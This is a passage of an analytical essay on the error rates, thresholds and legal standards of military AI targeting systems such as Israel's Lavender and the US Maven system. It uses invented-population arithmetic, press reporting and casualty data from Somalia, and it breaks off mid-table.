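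Two former senior military leaders told the Washington Post that an internal audit had found that some of the Israeli army's Arabic-language systems failed to recognize key slang. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and another source said the software could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. The Post also reported that Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists as it hired engineers, and that engineers and other technical staff made up 60 percent of the unit by October 2023. If so, the unit was relying more on machine translation while losing people who could correct it.

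### Several features from one source

Four suspicious features in a man's file may give an analyst fewer than four reasons to believe the man is a militant, depending on where the features came from. The analyst may still feel that he has four.

Suppose three traits each have a likelihood ratio of ten. They are independent if having one makes the others no more likely, both among members and among everyone else. In that case the ratios multiply to 1,000, and in the territory where 3 percent are members, a man with all three traits has a 97 percent chance of being a member. If the three traits are really one fact recorded three times, the combined ratio is still ten and his chance is 24 percent.

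A militant's cousin might belong to the family's WhatsApp group, phone the militant every week and visit his house on holidays. He would do these things because they are family, and the pattern would look the same whether or not he was a militant himself. According to +972's sources, Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives by mistake.

A well-designed algorithm can correct for part of this overlap between features. If the training data show that people who share a group with a militant usually phone him as well, the algorithm can learn to give the pair less weight than two separate signs. Simpler methods treat every feature as independent and count the cousin's family three times. No public source says how Lavender combines its features. Even a good algorithm can't protect against an error in the source. If the phone belongs to another man, the chat group, the calls and the locations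 are all wrong.

The older Israeli procedure was meant to deal with this. Analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources before it entered the army's target bank, three people told the Post. For Lavender, the rule was two pieces of intelligence from human sources, and two people said the army reduced that to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained soldiers sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction.

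An example with invented numbers shows what could be lost through the reduction. If an informant were 20 times as likely to name a member as to name anyone else, one informant's report would raise the chance that the man is a member from 24 percent to 86 percent. A second informant's report would raise it to 99 percent, provided that the two informants weren't repeating the same neighbour's rumour.

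Officers can apply any such rule only if they know where each piece of evidence came from. The Post's sources said that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from a person. One former senior official doubted that even the people writing the reports knew.

### Matching a face

Face recognition appears to provide independent evidence, since a photograph does not come from phone records. The soldier who spoke to the Post said the army obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes and compared them with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches appeared to be accurate. Such comparisons can help catch identity errors, because if the man at home is the target's brother, his face should not match the target's image.

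A match establishes only that the man in the house is the man in the database. If he was added to the database because of a misread exam list, the match will appear to confirm that he belongs there. The Post reported that some soldiers worried about this because nobody was checking whether the people were still active members. Andersin makes the legal version of this point in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, writing that such a system can identify a person but cannot assess whether he is a civilian or has stopped fighting.

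The matches can also be wrong. Andersin notes that poor light, movement and awkward camera angles make false matches more likely, and cites whistleblowers who said biometric systems in Gaza had flagged civilians as wanted militants, leading to wrongful arrests and interrogations.

The risk of a false match also grows with the number of photographs searched. Suppose a tool wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. Comparing a civilian with one wanted man's photograph carries almost no risk of a false match, but comparing him with 30,000 photographs gives him about a one in four chance of matching somebody. A checkpoint scan normally involves a search of many photographs. The Post does not make clear whether the soldiers compared people in their homes with one photograph or many, which greatly affects how reliable their matches were.

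### When weak signs add up

Armies still need proxies, because members of an armed group who live among civilians hide their membership, and anyone trying to find them has to rely on indirect signs. Human analysts use the same signs. An analyst who grows suspicious because a man keeps calling a rocket commander is also relying on a likelihood ratio, which he has probably never measured. Software at least applies the same weights to everybody. B. told +972 that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", which is a reasonable argument against leaving the judgment to exhausted and grieving people.

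Some proxies are very good. According to the Post, the Israeli military trained an algorithm to search satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. Farmers presumably seldom used that fabric on their fields. Analysts could also check the site again, which is easier than rechecking a person's loyalties.

Weak signs can also be strong evidence when combined. If five independent traits are each three times as common among members as among everyone else, any one of them raises a man's chance of being a member from 3 percent to about 8 percent, which is nearly useless, but all five together raise it to 88 percent. This is the best argument for a target-nominating classifier, since no analyst could keep track of so many small signs across a whole population.

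"The more information, and the more variety, the better," Sariel wrote in his book. He was right about variety, because one good feature from another source would add much more than a hundred more features from the same phone. The data on Gaza seem varied enough to offer some independent evidence. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), says they include phone records, satellite images, video surveillance, payments and family relations.

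The likelihood ratios also have to be right for the current population, because combining traits multiplies the errors along with the evidence. If each of the five traits is really twice as common among members, instead of three times, a man with all five has about a 50 percent chance of being a member, not 88 percent. The same error in one trait would hardly matter. War is likely to lower many of the ratios at once, because civilians start to move house, lose phones and call strangers for help. Militants can lower them further by avoiding the listed behaviour, and Sariel's examples have been available in English since 2021.

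## What do the threshold and the error rate decide?

A classifier ranks people, and someone has to decide how far down the ranking the army will go. Depending on that threshold, the same software can produce a list that is wrong about a tenth of the time or more than a third of the time.

### One classifier, two lists

Precision depends on the base rate, the false positive rate and the detection rate, which is the share of lawful targets whom the system nominates:

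precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

The numerator is the share of the whole population that the system nominates correctly, and the denominator is that share plus the share it nominates wrongly.

Suppose that 1,000,000 people live in an invented territory and 30,000 of them are members of the armed group, all of them lawful targets. The base rate is 3 percent. At a strict threshold, the system detects 60 percent of the members and wrongly nominates 0.2 percent of everyone else:

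precision = (0.03 × 0.6) ÷ [(0.03 × 0.6) + (0.97 × 0.002)] = 0.018 ÷ 0.01994 ≈ 90 percent

At a looser threshold, it detects 80 percent of the members and wrongly nominates 1.5 percent of the other 970,000 people.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold | Names added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members nominated | 18,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| Others nominated | 1,940 | 14,550 | 12,610 |
| Length of list | 19,940 | 38,550 | 18,610 |
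| Precision | 90% | 62% | 32% |

The last column matters most to an officer deciding whether to loosen the threshold. About two in three of the new names are wrong, but the longer list is still 62 percent correct because the names higher up the ranking are more often right. If he hears only the 62 percent figure, he may assume that each new name is more likely right than wrong.

Even on the strict list, people near the threshold are less likely to be members than the list's average suggests. Suppose a still stricter threshold would have nominated 15,000 members and 970 others. The strict list adds 3,970 names, and only 76 percent of those added are members. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that the protocol with Lavender was to act even without being sure the machine was right, because "statistically it's fine". The list's average accuracy can't support that claim about a man who only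 just cleared the threshold.

### The 90 percent check

The best-known figure about Lavender, 90 percent accuracy, comes from a manual check. According to +972's sources, intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected about two weeks into the war, and the army approved its sweeping use after they found that level of accuracy. Because the staff sampled only the system's own selections, the figure measures precision, the share of those selections that were correct. It doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed or what share of Gaza's civilians it marked.

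B., the senior officer, said that at its peak Lavender had generated 37,000 potential human targets. A 10 percent error rate would mean that it wrongly marked 3,700 of them, but only if the sample matched the later list.

The sample size is a minor problem. If the staff checked 400 names and found 40 wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate would be about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 wrong names on a list of 37,000.

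The threshold is a much bigger problem because it changed. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors were shouting at the officers to bring more. Nobody has published the threshold the staff used for their check, or the one that produced the list of 37,000. In the invented territory, a check of the strict list finds an error rate of about 10 percent. Someone who applied that rate to the looser list would expect some 3,900 wrong names, but it contains 14,550 of them.

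The true figure might also be below 3,700, if the staff ran the check at a looser threshold than the one used for the peak list. B.'s account makes this less likely, because he describes pressure only for more targets. The war probably also raised the error rate by making the proxies less reliable.

B. also said that the army went through its targets very quickly. If the army in the invented territory struck everyone on the strict list, 12,000 members would remain among about 980,000 people, a base rate of 1.2 percent. The next 18,610 names would be those in the table's last column. An army that demands the same number of targets every day will therefore get names that are less likely to be members over time, even if nobody proposes lowering the standard.

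The IDF deny that a kill list existed, and RUSI cautions that outsiders cannot settle such claims unless the IDF open their systems to inspection. The sources seem unlikely to have invented the 90 percent figure to discredit the army, because B., who cited it, also defended the system and said that it had "proven itself". But without the threshold, the definition and the sample size, the figure is weak evidence of how many people Lavender wrongly marked.

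The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". This may well be true when an analyst uses the software to examine the same number of suspects as before, but it is harder to believe of an army that also used the software to consider suspects ranked much lower.

### Police officers as correct hits

+972 describes the errors in two ways that do not quite agree. In its account of the check, it says that staff tested whether targets were affiliated with Hamas, which could be true of a traffic policeman. Later, it says that 10 percent of the targets were not members of Hamas's military wing. If the staff tested for affiliation, the 90 percent they counted as correct may have included civilians.

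Suppose the staff checked 400 names and passed 360. If 60 of those were policemen, clerks and rescue workers with no combat role, only 300 of the 400 were members under the ICRC's test, and the precision was 75 percent. At that rate, 9,250 of the 37,000 names would be wrong instead of 3,700. Both estimates hold only if the sample matched the list, which remains in doubt.

B. said the numbers changed constantly because they depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". A broader definition lengthens the list and also makes the check easier to pass, so an army that loosens both the threshold and the definition may see no change in its error rate. On the looser list in the invented territory, 14,550 names are wrong. If 10,695 of those people work for the police, a ministry or the rescue service, and reviewers count them as hits, measured precision will be 90 percent, the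 same as on the strict list. That would take an unusually large number of public employees, but a smaller number would still hide part of the decline in precision.

### What a miss is worth

Statisticians have a standard rule for choosing a threshold, which starts by putting a cost on each kind of mistake. Call the cost of a wrongful nomination W and the cost of missing a member M, and let p be the probability that a particular man is a member. If the system leaves him off the list, the expected cost is p × M. If it nominates him, the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Nominating him is the better choice when

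p × M > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W ÷ (W + M)

If a wrongful nomination is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be a 90 percent probability of membership. It should be 50 percent if the two are equally bad, and 33 percent if a miss is twice as bad.

The rule also gives the ratio implied by a threshold. An officer who nominates everyone with at least an 80 percent probability of membership treats one wrongful nomination as equal to four misses, even if nobody has written that ratio down.

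This calculation needs probabilities, and no public evidence shows that Lavender's ratings, which reportedly run from 1 to 100, are probabilities. The army can still work out the ratio by counting, as far as it can check who is a member. In the invented territory, moving from the strict to the looser threshold adds 6,000 members and 12,610 wrong names, or about 2.1 wrong names per member. An officer who approves the move treats a missed member as at least 2.1 times as bad as a wrongful nomination.

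Keeping the strict threshold also implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors. Compared with the still stricter threshold, it adds 970 wrong names and finds 3,000 more members, or about one wrong name for every three members. An officer who prefers it to both alternatives is therefore treating a missed member as between about a third as bad and 2.1 times as bad as wrongly nominating a civilian.

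Officers probably never think in such terms, and someone may have picked 80 because it is a round number. The ratio describes the trade implied by that choice, which may be quite different from the trade an officer would have made if shown the figures. The arithmetic also doesn't settle whether the law lets an army make such a trade.

A better objection is that no single ratio fits every case. Missing a brigade commander is worse than missing a recruit, and a civilian's death is irreversible, whereas an army may find a missed fighter later. The rule can allow for this if the army sets different thresholds for different people. If a junior fighter matters little, M is small, so the army should demand more certainty before nominating him.

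+972's sources describe the opposite. One of them, who defended the reliance on Lavender, said only senior commanders were worth an intelligence officer's time, and that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". He was weighing a third factor, the officer's time, which does matter in a war. But it is hard to see how a man who isn't important enough to justify an identity check can be important enough to justify the risk of bombing the wrong family.

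The daily changes in the threshold that B. described are hard to defend for a similar reason. If the army lowered the threshold because it had run out of names, the implied ratio changed from one day to the next, even though militants had not become more dangerous or civilians' lives less valuable.

### A low threshold with a good review

The best defence of a low threshold is that nobody dies from a nomination alone. If a careful review follows, most wrongful nominations waste only an analyst's time, so W is small and the army can reasonably set a low threshold.

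If reviewers reject 90 percent of the civilians on the looser list and keep 95 percent of the members, they pass 22,800 members and 1,455 civilians, a precision of 94 percent. The reviewed list then has more members and fewer civilians than the unreviewed strict list.

The argument depends entirely on the review. According to +972's sources, the only check on alleged junior militants in the early weeks was whether the target was male. If half of the 14,550 wrong names were women's, this check would remove 7,275 of them and raise precision from 62 to 77 percent. That is a large gain for a few seconds' work, but the check could not remove any of the remaining wrong names, because they would all be men's.

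The threshold also affects how long analysts can spend reviewing each name. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's "target factory" in the early days of the war, and that vetting a recommendation from Habsora or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. If all 300 did nothing but vet names for 12 hours a day, at five hours per name, they would need about 28 days for the strict list and about 54 days for the looser one. At the 20 seconds per target that B. said he spent, they would finish the looser list in under an hour. An army that lowers the threshold without adding analysts therefore has less time to review each name, and careful review is what would have made the lower threshold defensible.

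### Detecting vehicles and people in images

Maven's computer-vision models detect objects such as tanks, trucks and people in drone video and satellite images, rather than rating a named person's loyalties. They also have thresholds, and their published accuracy figures are just as easy to misread.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that an early version of Maven was about 80 percent accurate a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that more than half of the detections in the early deployment in Somalia were wrong. Both could be true, because a detector might correctly label 80 percent of the real vehicles in a video and still produce more false detections than true ones.

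In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven had correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 percent of the time. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises that report, adds that Maven's success rate dropped outside deserts, which dominated the training data. The models have probably improved since then.

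Manson's book has newer figures, though some may describe models that the military has since replaced. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine.

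At ten false detections per square kilometre, an area 20 kilometres by 20 would contain 4,000. If 200 military vehicles were hidden there and the models found 60 percent, analysts would have 120 correct detections among 4,120, a precision of about 3 percent. Kraus reports that the corps passed 267 targets to Ukraine on its busiest day, so people or other software presumably rejected most of the models' detections.

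Officials now talk more about speed. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) said that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80 percent (Defense One, 2025). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a think-tank explainer from 2026, states that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. It adds that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but gives no error rate to support this. The NGA probably has one, because it has created formal criteria for evaluating accuracy and accredited two models under them, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*.

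Whether a given error rate is tolerable depends on where the military uses the detector. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Manson relays the argument that errors matter less in a naval war, because most of the vessels in the area would be hostile. The argument relies on a high base rate, meaning a large share of hostile objects among all those the detector scans. Suppose a detector flags 70 percent of hostile objects and 5 percent of all others. Its precision, the share of flagged objects that are hostile, is 98 percent in a stretch of sea where 80 percent of the vessels are hostile, but 12 percent on city streets where 1 percent of the vehicles are hostile.

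Manson's second reason, given in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, is that a miss at sea hits water instead of the civilians it would hit in a city. W, the harm from being wrong, is therefore lower at sea. Both reasons favour a lower threshold there, provided that civilian ships have had time to leave. A fishing crew that never heard the warning could still be in the area, and the detector would have been tuned on the assumption that it wasn't.

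When the military uses a detector to protect civilians, a miss is worse than a false alarm, because a miss can kill somebody while a false alarm only delays a strike. Manson describes a drone strike that American forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the Maven team later ran the same video through the software, it detected him in less than a second. The threshold for "person" should be very low for this use, so a single threshold cannot work well for both protecting civilians and nominating targets.

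A correct detection can still lead to an attack on the wrong people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the military's observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said the three were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. A test of object detection would count the detection as a success, because there was a vehicle on the road.

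## How many wrong nominations are acceptable, and by what standard?

No treaty specifies what share of the people on a target list may be civilians. The law of war has rules for an attacker who is unsure whether a particular person is a civilian, and much of the argument over classifiers is about whether an error rate for a whole list can resolve an attacker's doubt about one person on it.

### Doubt and verification

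Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Article 57 requires whoever plans or approves an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. The protocol mainly governs wars between states. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified it, though both accept that they must distinguish fighters from civilians and take feasible precautions.

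Read literally, Article 50 would forbid almost every attack, since some doubt nearly always remains. Lawyers usually read it less strictly. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, writes that the law permits decisions made without absolute certainty as long as they are reasonable.

Which checks are feasible under Article 57 depends partly on time. Soldiers who see a crew loading a rocket may have seconds to check who the men are. An army that plans to bomb a man at home next week has days, so it would struggle to explain why it couldn't check whose phone it had been following.

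Elliott, a war crimes researcher, estimates in *Expedient or Reckless?* how much time lawyers had to review targets at the start of the Gaza war. The Israeli air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at any time, which would leave about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time per target, and doubts that they could review targets diligently at that pace. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that not every file needs a lawyer's review. That seems right, because Article 57 doesn't say who must verify targets. But Cox also recalled that his own reviews often found problems that non-specialists would have missed, and several times prevented strikes that would have killed civilians. An army that skips such reviews may be acting lawfully, but it will make some mistakes that it could have caught.

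In 2023, the US Department of Defense revised its *Law of War Manual* to require commanders to presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The old manual stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists", according to a commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series. The old manual also warned that a presumption might encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

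The difficulty is deciding how much information is enough. The manual requires an "honest and genuine belief" that the person is a lawful target, rejects any fixed standard of proof, and forbids attacks based on "mere speculation". In the Lieber Institute series, Geoffrey Corn, a professor of military law, compares this with a criminal trial, where telling jurors to presume innocence means almost nothing until someone also tells them how much proof overcomes the presumption. He worries that a commander could honestly hold a belief that no reasonable commander would share. Another contributor to the series objects that the manual's presumption is already stricter than the law requires.

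A classifier's score would probably count as information under the manual, since nothing in the text excludes statistics. If an officer knows that reviewers recently checked similar nominations and found nearly all of them correct, his belief that a nomination is correct rests on more than speculation. But if he knows only that the score is 87, he may hold that belief honestly without having reasonable grounds for it.

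### Near certainty and reasonable certainty

American policy has at times demanded more than the law does. For strikes outside recognised war zones, the Obama administration required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The Trump administration lowered the standard for the target's presence to "reasonable certainty".

No government appears to have published a percentage for either phrase, so two officers could both report near certainty when one means 85 percent and the other 99. Corn tried to define how much information different kinds of operation require, but critics replied that the law can't be any clearer than "reasonableness."

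Neither phrase necessarily covers a wrong nomination. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* explains that the first condition is about whether a specific individual is at the location, not whether he is a lawful target. Officers could be nearly certain that a man is at home without knowing that a classifier had wrongly nominated him because his pattern of phone calls resembles a policeman's.

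The condition about civilians might fill this gap if it covers the target himself. Officers would then have to be nearly certain that he isn't a civilian, and a one in ten chance that he is would fail on any ordinary reading of the words. If the condition covers only bystanders, it doesn't protect a wrongly nominated clerk who lives alone. Just Security treats it as an open question whether the Trump administration's version covers the target.

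The two uncertainties also combine. If a man has a 90 percent chance of being a member and, independently, a 95 percent chance of being at home, a strike on his home has only about an 86 percent chance of hitting a member.

### The case for a measured rate

Some officers who used Lavender were untroubled by the lack of certainty. "There was no 'zero-error' policy," one told +972 Magazine, and said the army treated mistakes statistically. Another said there is no time in war to build a case against every target, so an army accepts the software's margin of error and learns "to live with it". B., who trusted the statistics more than a grieving soldier, thought using them held people to "a certain norm and standard".

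Their argument has some merit, because people also choose wrong targets and armies rarely measure how often. According to Just Security, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal examined over 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017, before Maven reached the country. They found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. They attributed many of the deaths to flawed or outdated intelligence that confused civilians with combatants. An army that knows its list is 10 percent wrong at least knows more about its errors than the coalition did.

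But knowing the rate brings an obligation to reduce it. Kwik accepts that some failures of military AI are genuine accidents that nobody could have foreseen. He imagines a drone that passes every test and then kills civilians because the pattern on their traditional clothes confuses the software when seen from one particular angle. The first such death may be excusable. Kwik argues that once the risk is knowable, the spirit of the law requires all feasible steps to prevent another. He offers his framework for doing so as good practice, not as binding law.

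An army that checks several hundred names and finds a tenth of them wrong can also see who was wrongly nominated. If many were policemen or had bought second-hand phones, it can look for others like them. But according to +972's sources, the Israeli army's check led it to examine nominations less closely, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that measuring errors makes an army more careful.

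Comparing error rates also leaves out the length of the list. +972's sources said that in earlier wars the army marked only a few dozen senior operatives for attack at home, after a long process for each. If analysts got 20 percent of 50 such names wrong and a classifier got 10 percent of 37,000 wrong, the classifier would have half the error rate but make 3,700 mistakes instead of ten. Saying that it spared civilians by replacing human analysts would be misleading, because those analysts could never have produced 37,000 names.

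A defender of the classifier can answer that the longer list also includes far more fighters, who would otherwise have gone on fighting. This is a fair reply, but the defender is then arguing that finding the extra fighters justifies the extra mistakes, not that the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

### A judgment about each person

Those who reject a tolerated error rate point out that Article 50 protects each person individually. The IDF's official position is close to theirs, since its rules require an analyst to examine each nomination. So the army and many of its critics agree on the standard but disagree about whether officers met it.

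Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that software can turn legal judgments into calculations. Dorsey writes mainly about proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm in relation to the expected military advantage. One example is the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number that armies use when weighing expected civilian deaths. Dorsey also notes that people tend to think errors in advisory software are harmless because they assume a human will correct them.

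If an officer approves 100 nominations one at a time, and each man has a 90 percent chance of being a member, the officer may reasonably believe that each one is a member. Yet he also knows that about ten of the hundred are probably civilians. Article 50 deals with each decision separately, so he might comply with it a hundred times and still expect to kill ten civilians by mistake. The person who set the threshold cannot rely on that separation as an excuse, because he chose the policy for the whole list and those ten deaths were its predictable result.

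Individual judgment also involves statistics, however, because analysts rely on likelihood ratios too, usually without measuring them. A twenty-second look at a file counts as an individual judgment in a formal sense, but it would catch very few wrong nominations.

A proper review can add information that the score doesn't contain. The Israeli officer opened a spreadsheet and found that it listed students taking exams, which a better estimate of the system's precision wouldn't have shown him. The defensible version of this position therefore allows statistical evidence but requires somebody to look, whenever there is time, for facts about the particular man that could show the nomination to be wrong.

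### A standard that varies with the harm

A third group accepts that certainty comes in degrees but holds that the degree required depends on the attack. The revised manual leans toward this view, because it lists circumstances that affect what is reasonable, including the time available, the danger to friendly forces, the expected military advantage and "the risks to civilians from an erroneous decision".

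*Uncertainty in the law of targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) likewise offers a framework for thinking about uncertainty rather than a single threshold of certainty for attacking a target. Schmitt later wrote in the Lieber Institute series that the revised manual's approach was sensible, arguing that some doubt doesn't always rule out an attack.

If this view were applied consistently, an army would need unusually strong evidence before bombing a junior suspect at home, because a mistake there may kill a whole family. Two of +972's sources said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative whom Lavender marked. This allowance assumes that the man is an operative, since killing him and his family would otherwise bring no military advantage.

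Suppose an army bombs 100 homes, and each strike kills the nominated man and five civilian relatives. If every nomination is correct, five civilians die for each member of the enemy force killed. If precision is 90 percent, 510 civilians die for 90 members, or 5.7 for each. If it is 62 percent, 538 die for 62 members, or 8.7 for each. An officer who weighs civilian deaths against military advantage without allowing for wrong nominations will always underestimate the deaths and overestimate the advantage.

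The usual objection to a sliding standard is that it can become too permissive. Haque (2012) argues in *Killing in the Fog of War* that if soldiers merely balance the harms of the two possible mistakes, they may sometimes intentionally kill people who are almost certainly civilians. For example, if an army considers missing a certain commander 19 times as bad as killing a civilian by mistake, it should attack anyone with more than a 5 percent chance of being him under the balancing rule, even though a man just above that threshold has a nearly 95 percent chance of being someone else.

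Haque's remedy is a minimum standard that applies however much is at stake. A soldier may not intentionally kill someone whom he believes to be a civilian, or whom he doesn't reasonably believe to be a combatant. Even when this standard is met, the expected gains must be large enough to justify the risk of killing an innocent person.

*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a minimum standard but replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, which lawyers usually take to mean more likely than not. That is about as close as this debate comes to a numerical threshold. The paper also rejects Haque's further requirement above that minimum, because it would count the same moral consideration twice.

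Even a 50 percent floor would rule out some of the nominations a classifier can make. In the invented territory of a million people, the looser list was 62 percent correct overall, which is above that floor, but only 32 percent of the names the army added by loosening the threshold were correct, so most of those men must have fallen below it. A floor protects each person, so an army has to test it on the people just above the threshold rather than on the list as a whole.

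One hard case still supports Schmitt's side. A driver speeds towards a checkpoint and ignores every signal, and the soldiers think there is a 30 percent chance that he is a suicide bomber. A strict floor forbids them to shoot him, although waiting could kill them all. This is a problem for Haque, but it has little to do with nominations, which an army usually makes well before it attacks. Where there is time to investigate, a floor combined with a standard that rises with the number of people in the building seems the easiest of these positions to defend. A floor of 50 percent seems far too low, since a thousand strikes on men who barely cleared it would kill almost 500 civilians by mistake, not counting any relatives killed with the targets.

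### Somalia before and after Maven

The officers' case for a measured rate would be much stronger if machine-assisted targeting made fewer mistakes than human targeting. Companies and armies often claim that it does. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's recent focus on civilian protection, and a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians in war. The IDF also claim greater accuracy. None of them has published the comparison that would prove it, in which people with and without the software judge the same cases and a third party establishes the right answers. The closest published comparison is the 2024 report on Maven's image recognition, in which human analysts did better, but the models have changed since.

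In November 2026, Shabibi tried to address the question by looking at deaths. The analysis, for The Intercept and the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, compares the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia, according to Katrina Manson's reporting. Airwars collects reports of civilian harm, many of them local, and its standard grading rates a report "fair" if two or more credible sources support it and US forces were probably active nearby.

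Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures. The last two columns of this table follow from the first two.

| | Alleged US strikes | Civilians killed (minimum) | Deaths per strike | Change in deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before Maven | 64 | 25 | 0.39 | |
| Two years after | 153 | 79 | 0.52 | Up by about a third |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Shabibi notes that a system built to find targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes. If Maven did cause the increase in strikes, the civilian deaths from the additional strikes are a consequence of the software,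 even without any rise in deaths per strike.

The share of strikes that killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five. With so few strikes, the rise might be due to chance. If the underlying risk hadn't changed, a gap of about that size would still appear roughly a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted the requirement of near certainty that civilians would be safe (The Intercept, 2019). A retired US brigadier general said that the burden of proof for targeting people had "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without Maven.

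The comparison is harder to interpret because the looser standard took effect about nine months before Maven arrived. The "before" period therefore mixes about 15 months under the strict standard with nine under the looser one. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven's arrival would hold that standard constant, but it would leave even fewer strikes to count.

No one outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven, and Shabibi concedes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to support firm conclusions. The conclusion that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm in Somalia is fair, but the figures are weak evidence that it increased harm. They are also slight evidence against a dramatic improvement, especially since Maven's first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia and should have performed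 best there. But looser rules could have hidden a real improvement.

The death counts are also uncertain. An earlier tally, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, put civilian deaths at between 91 and 167, counting only incidents that it graded "fair" or that US forces had confirmed. The US military's own estimate was five. The two periods in the new analysis add up to at least 104 deaths, which is above Airwars' earlier minimum, so the new count may include weaker reports or ones that arrived later.

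Because official and outside counts are so far apart, an army has no credible count of its past mistakes and can't show that its software has reduced the number. The US military has still not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025, according to Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*.

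## Who sets these parameters, and what happens when an insider objects?

The law of war puts duties on whoever plans or approves an attack. But before a nomination reaches that person, developers have picked training examples from files that other people compiled for other reasons, and commanders have said how many names they need. Journalists have traced many of these choices to organisations in Israel and the United States, but hardly ever to a named individual.

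### Tracing the four choices

The army wanted Lavender's long lists because its policy had changed. According to +972 Magazine's sources, "human target" used to mean a senior operative whom the army could kill at home under the rules of its International Law Department. After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. Intelligence staff could not investigate tens of thousands of junior men one by one, so this decision also meant, perhaps unintentionally, that the army would check each name less carefully. Nobody has said publicly who made this decision, or whether the department's lawyers agreed.

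Technical staff made the narrower choices. A military data science team trained Lavender. Colonel Yoav said in his talk that "we" determine the threshold, which suggests that his AI centre set it. But B. said the threshold fell on days when there were too few names, so someone tracking the daily total could change it too.

No outside company seems to have helped make these choices. The Washington Post found that Unit 8200's leaders considered hiring Palantir for data mining but decided to build their own tools.

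The American military divides the work more formally, at least for fixed sites such as bases and depots. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplies a classification of each site. Targeting officers at the regional command must then confirm that the site is currently a lawful target, and doctrine forbids them to accept an inherited classification unchecked. A military lawyer reviews the nomination before the commander decides. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, the regional command was US Central Command (CENTCOM).

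Palantir has a larger role in the United States than in Israel. In March 2026, the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven Smart System a "program of record", which gives it long-term status. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

| Choice | Israel (Lavender) | United States (Maven) | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
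| Labels | Analysts categorised people, and the data science team chose which files to train on | The DIA classifies fixed sites | Who defined "Hamas operative" for the training data, and whether a lawyer saw the definition |
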